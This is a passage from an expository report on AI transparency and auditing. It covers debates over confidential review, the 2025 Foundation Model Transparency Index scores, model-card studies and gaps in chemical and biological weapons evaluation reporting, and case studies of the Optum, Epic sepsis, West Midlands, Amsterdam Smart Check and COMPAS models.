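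Government institutes have more standing with companies. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. Official testers can also miss a great deal. NIST tested face-recognition products for years before it measured whether they worked equally well for different groups, and it began only after outside researchers had shown that the question mattered. A reviewer with the power to block a product also needs to be able to test it. The FDA can keep a medical device off the market, but Raji and colleagues say it has largely relied on companies' own figures when assessing devices that use AI.

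A standing committee, such as the one that advises West Midlands Police in England, can follow the same organisation for years and ask what it did with earlier advice. Evaluators inside a company could learn more, because they might see models that the company never intends to release. But they would share offices with the people they review and might grow reluctant to embarrass them, as some inspectors in other industries have.

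The reviewers with the best access are therefore usually not the ones who can publish most freely. Raji and colleagues examined ten third-party audit schemes and list only three as requiring disclosure of the audit's contents. The PCAOB uses a compromise. When it finds defects at an audit firm, it keeps some of them secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problem, but its clients may never learn that there was one. If the bank had refused loans unfairly for three years, a similar arrangement might protect future applicants but leave earlier ones unaware that they had a claim.

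### The sceptics' case

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the assumption behind all these proposals, that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. An auditor with all the weights of a large language model might still be unable to predict how it will respond to an unusual request. Another auditor might understand that a benefits model singles out immigrants but have no power to make the agency stop using it. Much of what goes wrong may also happen outside the model. If overworked officials approve every accusation that the software suggests, a review of the code will not reveal it.

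Confidentiality creates a further difficulty. According to *Transparent to whom?* (2018), nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. A review behind closed doors has a very small audience, and outsiders cannot easily tell how critical it is. They have to trust the reviewers instead of the developer, and may have no better reason to. Pasquale himself cites David Levine, a law professor who studied disputes over secret voting-machine software and doubts that a body chosen by the government would reliably protect the public. Levine feared that state agencies could undermine the body that was supposed to check the software.

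A weak review may also be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise ask questions. Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022) argues that audits will not hold companies accountable for harm while the term "audit" is ambiguous and the standards are inadequate. According to HCLTech's summary, *AI audit washing*, the report concludes that poor audits are meaningless at best and at worst distract from or excuse harms.

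The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, using a test method that it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Clearview could cite this score to its critics, but as Raji and colleagues point out, it did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected its photographs of faces. Legally required audits can have the same problem. New York City ordered audits of AI hiring tools in 2021, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

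In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call current approaches to auditing potentially harmful. They think that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", and that standards written by the industry lack credibility and undermine better efforts. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, looks for a remedy inside companies. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written when US legislators seemed unwilling to act, she recommended codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers already know which files a company would prefer not to disclose, which gives them a clear advantage over auditors.

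### How supporters reply

Supporters can answer that a reviewer does not need to understand everything about a model. An auditor can measure how often the bank refuses equally qualified men and women without knowing what each weight does. The job is easier when the question is precise. Raji and colleagues would replace "Is there bias?" with a question such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule of US housing law. Another reply is to use models that people can understand, which De Laat prefers, as do Busuioc and colleagues. But neither reply helps much with a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

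Most supporters agree that reviewers need power as well as access. Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* treats the demand for transparency as only a first step, and Shneiderman's slides mention subpoenas and powers to enforce recommendations. The example of the advertising complaints body suggests that reviewers may not need such powers themselves if they are backed by a regulator that can impose real penalties. This answers the objection in principle, but the objection still applies to voluntary schemes without such a regulator.

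Critics of audit washing mostly want to improve audits. Goodman and Trehu say that audits could become a robust check on AI, and Manheim and colleagues want public standards boards like those in other industries. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would also help, because an honest label makes it harder to pass off a light check as a thorough one. But a company could still advertise a model as "independently audited" and give the level only in the small print. Standards can also be too detailed. Raji and colleagues cite accounting research in which strict rules encouraged auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

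The public still has to trust someone under these measures, but it has better reasons to do so if, for example, the company did not choose the reviewer, the review method is published, and a supervisor can withdraw the reviewer's accreditation. Uninvited researchers remain useful even under a good scheme because they can check whether the official reviewers have missed something.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

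People who want to publish, to withhold or to review in confidence mostly accept that hidden errors hurt people and that leaked data does too. They disagree about how often these things happen and what would prevent them, so much depends on the answers to seven questions:

- **Do readers of published documents understand models better and make better decisions?** If they do not, publication mainly helps when experts or journalists interpret the documents for everyone else.
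- **Do independent reviewers find serious faults that developers have missed or hidden?** If they seldom do, it is hard to justify the cost.
- **How much do reviewers need to see?** If sending inputs to a model reveals most faults, uninvited researchers can do much of the work and the case for confidential access is weaker.
- **How easily can someone extract personal data from what a developer discloses?** The answer may be different for a table of approval rates, a set of weights and the training records.
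- **How much does disclosure help people game or attack a model?** If fraudsters can learn the same things by trial and error, secrecy costs honest applicants something and gains the bank little.
- **Do reviewers stay independent, and do companies act on what they find?** If not, the sceptics are right that a review may only make a bad model look safe.
- **Can laws and technical methods show reviewers more without exposing the same material to everyone?** If they cannot, confidential review loses its main advantage over publication.

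## What published documentation tells its readers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough count of what AI companies publish. In December 2025 it reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to just under 41.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies on the same 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Of the questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and paid human work, 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. A company earns one point for each question that its public information answers well enough. To get the point for data size, for example, it has to state how much data it trained on. The points reward disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company that reports using a huge amount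 of electricity earns the same point as one that reports using little.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to fill in a report, down from 14 of 19 the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six companies that had not submitted one but seemed too important to leave out.

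Two members of the team scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The team then sent the scores to the companies, which could object or supply more information, and this raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much work it put into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal information no outsider would have found, such as how they organise their staff.

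| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Flagship model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Open |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Closed |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Open |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Open |
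| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | New | Closed |

The 17-point drop in the average is not a reliable measure of how much openness was lost in a year, because the researchers rewrote the test and the mix of companies changed. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were altered versions of old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the last stage of development. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49.

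Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta described the behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 in a technical report, but published no technical report for Llama 4. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret, because the researchers scored an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed-weight one in 2025. Several large companies therefore disclosed less than before, but the overall decline was probably smaller than 17 points.

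No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers some of the same companies, but its reviewers graded overall safety, of which transparency was only one part. Anthropic came first, helped by relatively strong transparency. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades.

Another count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 had results available by launch day. The developers may have run other tests without publishing them. Because the figure combines nearly six years of releases, it doesn't show whether developers publish results more often for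 recent models.

### What companies leave out

The 13 companies in the transparency index were most secretive about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for the data's basic properties, such as its size and the mix of languages. They did little better on how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effects on the economy and society (29%). They were fairly open about what they expect of other people, earning 69% of the points for their rules on acceptable use and 75% for the safeguards they offer or recommend to people who build on their models.

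Twelve of the companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. The researchers say this is because good scores sell products, while a published risk may be cited in a lawsuit.

Few of these results are easy to check. Two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their ability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. None of the companies disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a score of 90% on a mathematics test could reflect mathematical ability or answers memorized from that data.

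A disclosed number can still leave readers unsure how to interpret it. Ten companies said nothing about the main environmental effects of building their models. Meta did report on them, and put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. It also gave a total of zero under another accounting method, which credits the company for its clean electricity. Both figures are in the same model card, and a newspaper could quote either.

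IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The researchers conclude that companies mostly choose how open to be, because the market neither forces nor prevents disclosure. IBM's example partly supports this, but IBM and Writer, the only two companies to reveal what their models cost, reported totals of about $10 million and $7–8 million. The companies thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it, and they have more to lose if a rival learns their methods. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its approach.

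Customers may influence how much a company discloses more than principle or security does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask about data and tests, which few people do when choosing a chatbot. If a bank buys a loan model, its lawyers will want to know where the borrowers' records came from.

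### Open weights and closed records

The companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points and the others 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. Those two averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far better known, averaged 30. Writer did not release its weights and still came second overall.

Open weights do not show what data the developer trained on, and the documents published with them often don't either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data description that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source. Mozilla also mentions a more complete release, by a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

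### What is in a typical model card

The companies in the index are a tiny part of the field. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers Hugging Face, a website where 20,455 user accounts had published 74,970 models by October 2022. About 43% of the models had a model card, and those models accounted for 90% of downloads.

Liang and colleagues used a keyword search to find which subjects the 32,111 cards covered. Almost three quarters had a section on training. Only 17% had one on the model's limitations, 15% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact, and software had written most of the environmental sections. The average card was 191 words long. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, with 39% covering limitations and 47% evaluation. One of the main reasons for inventing model cards was to report results for different groups of people. The evaluation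 sections tended to give a single score for the whole test set, so a reader could not see whether the model worked worse for women or older people, for instance.

These findings are now four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's design, evaluation measures and computing needs, and roughly 60% covered uses to avoid. Over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how a person could make sense of the model's outputs. The 100 cards were chosen for variety and are not comparable with every card on the site, so the results do not show that evaluation sections have become six times as common.

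A popular model is not necessarily well documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted words related to safety and governance in the cards of open-weight models. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the differences between cards. The developer mattered much more, and Meta and Google used such words more often than Alibaba's Qwen team. Liang and colleagues had found longer and fuller cards among the most popular models, but they measured different things in a different set of models. Counting words is also a crude method, since a card can mention safety often without reporting any tests.

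According to the 2026 paper, many cards also do not disclose which other models were used to develop the one they describe. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one generated, or use an older one to evaluate the new one's answers. The new model may pick up the older model's faults, and a user who doesn't know about the connection has no reason to look for them.

### Reading one report closely

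The long reports from leading AI companies contain far more than these cards do. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports from spring 2025 to see how the companies had tested whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They used a checklist called STREAM, which McCaslin had helped write, and invited the companies to dispute the results.

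OpenAI's report on its model o3 included a test by the organisation SecureBio, in which the model has to find out what went wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no more dangerous than o1, at least in this respect.

OpenAI had also stated that each question asked for a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must select all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3, the newer model, scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have reached the highest score the easier version could meaningfully measure, which would explain why it didn't show that o3 was better.

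The o3 report gave a reader some things to check and left others to trust:

| Subject | What the reader can do |
|---|---|
| The 59% score | Repeat the test, with access to the model and the questions |
| The form of the questions | Compare it with SecureBio's recommended method and see that OpenAI's was easier |
| Scores of human experts | Judge whether the model does better than a specialist |
| Margin of error | Nothing, because OpenAI gave none for this test |
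| How OpenAI got the model to do its best | Trust OpenAI, because the report did not describe this fully |
| Which result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion | Trust OpenAI, because it did not commit itself to one |

The fifth row is easy to overlook. Models often do much better with careful instructions, several attempts or the right software tools. A company that made little effort to get good results from a dangerous model could truthfully report a low score for it. None of the three reports fully described this part of the testing.

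Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave margins of error for the virology test, but it compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Readers of Google's report could learn that the model had improved on its predecessors, but not that it performed as well as experts, which is the more alarming result.

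Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a set of 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure. Private questions are less likely to leak into training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary, and keeping the other 32 secret.

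These were among the most detailed reports of their time, but Google's met at most five of the 19 applicable checklist points on any one test. Of the full checklist's 23 points, 16 were at least partly covered by one or more of the three reports. The companies could therefore improve a lot just by copying each other, and none could easily argue that a detail was too dangerous to publish when a competitor had already published the same kind.

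Private tests remain common. In the system card for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports results on difficult conversations modelled on examples from its own products. It introduced this test because its models had nearly reached the top score on the older ones. The new test is probably more realistic than an invented one, but outsiders cannot see the conversations or check how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI also warns in the card that its figures for older models may differ slightly from those published at launch, because it used the latest versions of those models. A reader comparing the new card with an old one might mistake the difference for an error.

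### Finding and comparing the information

Public information can still be hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the index researchers searched websites, papers and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent built on Claude 4 search the same kinds of sources. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 of the 100 questions per company, while the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight. The researchers were specialists who spent weeks searching and still overlooked a good deal of what the companies had published, so an ordinary customer would find much less.

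The agent was best at collecting small pieces of information from many pages and worst at questions that required close reading of a few long documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, so an expert had to check everything. Newer models would probably do better. An AI assistant that reads a 200-page system card and answers questions about it might help more people than another summary by the developer, if they can check its answers against the text.

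Comparing models is also difficult. In September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within a week, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to present the differences on Pokémon-style cards in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. They found that companies often run different tests, or run the same test with different versions, tools or settings. On several familiar tests, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that small differences are hard to interpret. Some of the most important statements, such as OpenAI's description of its Astra model as its "most aligned", don't come from such tests at all.

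Outsiders' results have the same weakness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 19 organisations. Of these, 202 lacked one or both of two basic settings, the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Only 27 results came from OpenAI, so at least 175 of the incomplete ones came from others. On one mathematics test, the reported scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Somebody who compared the lowest of these scores with a competitor's 98.9% could conclude that the competitor was much better, even if the two models were equally good.

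### Trust and judgement

Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation changes how often people download a model. They picked 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote new cards of about 600 words, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added. They did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, to account for anything that affected the whole site, such as a holiday.

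Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no clear change. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but because downloads clearly rose only in the smaller batch, the experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users. It is better evidence about how long cards take to write. If a useful card takes 40 minutes, lack of time is a poor excuse for not writing one.

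Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that the cards had helped anyone to choose well. A card that describes a model's faults should put some people off. If a hospital reads that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" and looks for another one, the card has helped the hospital even though the model was downloaded one less time. An average over 42 models can't separate downloads by people who understood the model better from downloads by people who were reassured by a tidy page.

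Trust and judgement need separate tests. Kizilcec (2016) studied what amount of explanation sustains people's trust in a system, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) studied whether people who can see how a model works notice its mistakes. A company that wants customers might be satisfied with trust. For a loan officer deciding whether to overrule a score, noticing mistakes matters much more, because extra trust in a wrong score makes the decision worse.

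The examples from Reed and colleagues suggest that reporting the experts' scores and the form of the questions could improve readers' judgement. Each detail took a line or two to state and changed the sensible conclusion about a model. But Reed and colleagues study AI testing for a living and knew which details were missing. Most readers of the o3 report would have had no reason to doubt that two scores of 59% meant no progress. A longer report would not have helped them unless OpenAI, or someone who understood the test, had also explained why the scores might be misleading.

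## What independent reviews have found

An independent review is most useful when it finds a fault that the developer has missed or hidden. The reviews below examined two medical models, two that public bodies built to pick out suspects, and one that US courts use to assess defendants. Outsiders made the main discovery in some of these cases but not all.

### A health-care model that predicted costs

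Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and quicker appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. They often use a commercial model to choose these patients, and health systems apply such models to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these models. Press reports later named Optum as its developer.

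The researchers worked at universities and hospitals and had no part in building the model. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital that used it. They could see the risk scores, the data behind them, the quantity the model predicted and what happened to the patients afterwards, which is far more than most outsiders can see.

The developer had left race out of the inputs, and the model worked as designed. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar health care costs. But when the researchers counted chronic illnesses, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, which admitted the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

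This happened because the model predicted how much a patient would cost, while the hospital wanted to know how much care the patient needed. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A sick person who seldom saw a doctor therefore got a low score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

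To check this explanation, they trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and about 27% when it predicted chronic conditions.

The developer then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. The developer had enough data to find the fault before the researchers did, but had apparently not compared its scores with patients' health.

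### Epic's sepsis alerts

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from Epic Systems, a patient-records software company, to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, and did not need to know how the model calculated the scores.

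Epic's internal documents had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the researchers tested, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or two thirds. Doctors would have dealt with about seven false alarms for every correct one. Many of the correct alarms would have given them no new information, since the model identified only 183 patients whom they had failed to give antibiotics in time.

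Epic replied that hospitals need to adjust the model to their own patients before using it. Another part of the disagreement was about timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours after it began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. Epic's figures may therefore have been honest, but doctors gain little from a warning about a patient they are already treating.

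A later study at the same hospital supports this explanation. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues left out scores recorded after doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. The model then did about as well as chance, so much of its apparent skill came from data that doctors had created by acting on their own suspicions. Epic had meanwhile revised the model, and the health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company now advised hospitals to train it on their own data first.

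Any hospital that used the model could have run the same comparison, because it had both the scores and the patients' records. For other products, researchers have to collect the correct answers themselves, as they did for *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face-analysis software. Such comparisons can reveal serious faults without access to a model's weights, but they require knowing the correct answers.

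### The violence model in the West Midlands

The ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police examined a model called Most Serious Violence before anyone used it. The model estimated how likely people already known to the police were to commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. It was part of the National Data Analytics Solution, a government-funded project to build analytical tools for the police, which the force led with the consultancy Accenture as a contractor.

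The team presented the tool to the committee in November 2019 and said it was nearly ready for use. The team wrote in its submission, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), that it had found "no significant data quality issues or gaps" and that inaccurate forecasts would have minimal impact on individual rights. It had left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce the risk of bias. A reviewer from outside the project had already examined the methods and results for the contractor and suggested several technical improvements.

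The model's inputs included a person's age, past arrests, connections to other people in police records, time since first being a victim of crime, and mentions of knives in intelligence reports. The team's slides, published as *NDAS* (2019), gave these results for the West Midlands:

| Cutoff score | People flagged | Later charged with serious violence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
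| 60% | 2,016 | 371 | 18.4% | 30.8% |
| 70% | 705 | 240 | 34.0% | 19.9% |
| 80% | 200 | 101 | 50.5% | 8.4% |
| 82% | 136 | 74 | 54.4% | 6.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged people whom the police later charged with such an offence. Recall is the share of all such offenders whom the model flagged. A higher cutoff gives fewer false accusations but misses more offenders. At the cutoff the team favoured, the model missed about 94% of them.

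According to the minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2019), members asked whether a tool with 54% precision was fit for purpose. Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented it, replied that only about 1,300 of the 2.4 million people in the data had committed a first offence of this kind. On the team's figures, a flagged person was about a thousand times as likely as the average person in the data to face such a charge, so the model seemed to identify people at higher risk. But the committee pointed out that the police might already have considered the same people high-risk. In that case the model would have added little, however high its precision.

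Members also asked what would happen to people the model wrongly flagged, whether a human checked the links between individuals, and how someone could complain. They had seen no legal advice on the model and no data protection assessment specific to it. Almost all of them thought its precision was very low. They voted unanimously to ask for more information before giving any advice.

By spring 2020 the model had failed for a different reason. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), which contains the committee's comments from March and the police replies from May, describes coding errors that made the model unviable. One committee member warned that an inaccurate model could have led to sanctions against people whom the police had no reasonable basis to suspect, but was pleased that the team had evaluated its own work and identified the flaws.

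The developers discovered the errors themselves. The committee had received a briefing note and a presentation, and the minutes do not record any member inspecting code or data. Its questions may have encouraged the team to look harder, but Dale had told the November meeting that work on the false positives was already under way. The contractor's reviewer had apparently not spotted the errors either.

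The committee had been sceptical even while the results still looked good, and it remained so in July 2020, when the team returned with a very different version that listed the 100 people at greatest risk. According to the minutes, one member felt that the team was pushing the project forward "no matter what" while the committee kept raising the same concerns. The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the model. The team had not explained how the model would improve on existing decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how the police would avoid injustice to young people.

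It is less certain that this advice stopped the model. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution*, a later paper about a different tool, the team wrote that it had paused the work "due to the inclusion of predictive analytics", and did not mention the coding errors or the committee's vote. The new tool displayed information about violent crime that the police already held, and made no predictions about individuals. In November 2021 the committee advised approving it with minor amendments, but noted that the team had not followed an earlier recommendation about flagging vulnerable people, and that the reason was unclear.

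The public can reconstruct all this because the Police and Crime Commissioner publishes the committee's agendas, briefing notes, minutes and advice. These papers also record failures that the police could easily have kept to themselves. At the July 2020 meeting, for example, the force's data lab reported that it could not build a useful model to predict violence from reports of community tension, and the committee praised the lab for dropping the idea. Regular meetings with outsiders may therefore help even if the outsiders never find an error, because the developers have to explain what happened to the tools they presented earlier.

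### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam spent years trying to build a welfare-fraud model that would avoid the failures of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The model, Smart Check, was meant to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a job caseworkers were doing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, wrongly suspect fewer, and save up to €2.4 million a year.

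*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) is an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave the reporters access to several versions of its model and to data on how the model had assessed real applicants. Lighthouse Reports had earlier obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, but Amsterdam was unusually willing to let outsiders see a failed experiment.

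Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, and the city left out sex, nationality and age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. When they tested the first version for bias, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, since other inputs could partly stand in for it. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, and the difference largely disappeared in their tests.

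In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications. The bias had reversed, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, but was no better at picking the right ones. The city ended the project that November.

City staff found the first bias in their own tests and the second in the pilot, so the case is weak evidence that outsiders notice what developers miss. It is better evidence for testing a model on new cases before relying on it. The reporters' investigation was still useful because it let other cities learn that a standard correction for bias had worked on old cases but failed on new ones.

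The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had also opposed the project because it treated welfare applicants as potential fraudsters. No bias test could have answered that objection, which would have stood even if the model's error rates had been perfectly even. The council had no more access to the model than the developers did, but its members knew what an investigation was like for the person under suspicion.

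### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair error

Amsterdam's developers had to decide what kind of equality they wanted before they could test for it. The best-known dispute over that choice concerns COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, published a study in 2009 that reported 68% accuracy, with little difference in accuracy between Black and white men.

For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They could not see Northpointe's formula. They matched the scores of more than 7,000 people to court records and checked whom the authorities charged with a new crime over the next two years. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", which gives these results:

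| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Faced a new charge within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white people were much more likely than Black people to have been labelled lower risk.

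Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* that a judge needs to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, and that a higher-risk label meant about the same for both groups. The last row supports them. If anything, the label was slightly more often correct for Black defendants.

Both sides had calculated correctly, and no better formula could have satisfied them both unless it had predicted reoffending perfectly. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

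FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The four terms, with reoffending as the example, are:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- **TPR**, the true-positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the model flags. It is the same thing as recall.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It is the same thing as precision.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the model flags anyway.

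The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. A fraction PPV of all flags are correct, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate, and N cancels out.

The West Midlands committee had asked for results as numbers of people instead of technical rates, which also makes this argument easier to follow. Suppose a model has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the model flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the model also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 40%.

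In the second group, the base rate is 25%. The model flags 150 of the 250 people who reoffend and 100 of the 750 who do not, so the false-positive rate is about 13%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the model catches the same share of reoffenders in each, yet people who do not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

The developer could equalise the false-positive rates, but then either the PPV or the share of reoffenders caught would differ between the groups. If the model kept the same PPV and brought the first group's false-positive rate down to 13%, it could catch only 20% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% in the second group. If it kept catching 60% in both, flagged people in one group would be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the other. The developer could avoid this trade-off only if the base rates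 were equal or the model were perfect, aside from useless solutions such as flagging nobody.

The COMPAS figures fit the identity too. For Black defendants, 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 gives 0.45, and for white defendants, 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 gives 0.23. The second and third factors also differ between the groups. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false-positive rate would have been about 27%. The different base rates explain most of the gap that ProPublica found, but some of it comes from how COMPAS performed in each group.

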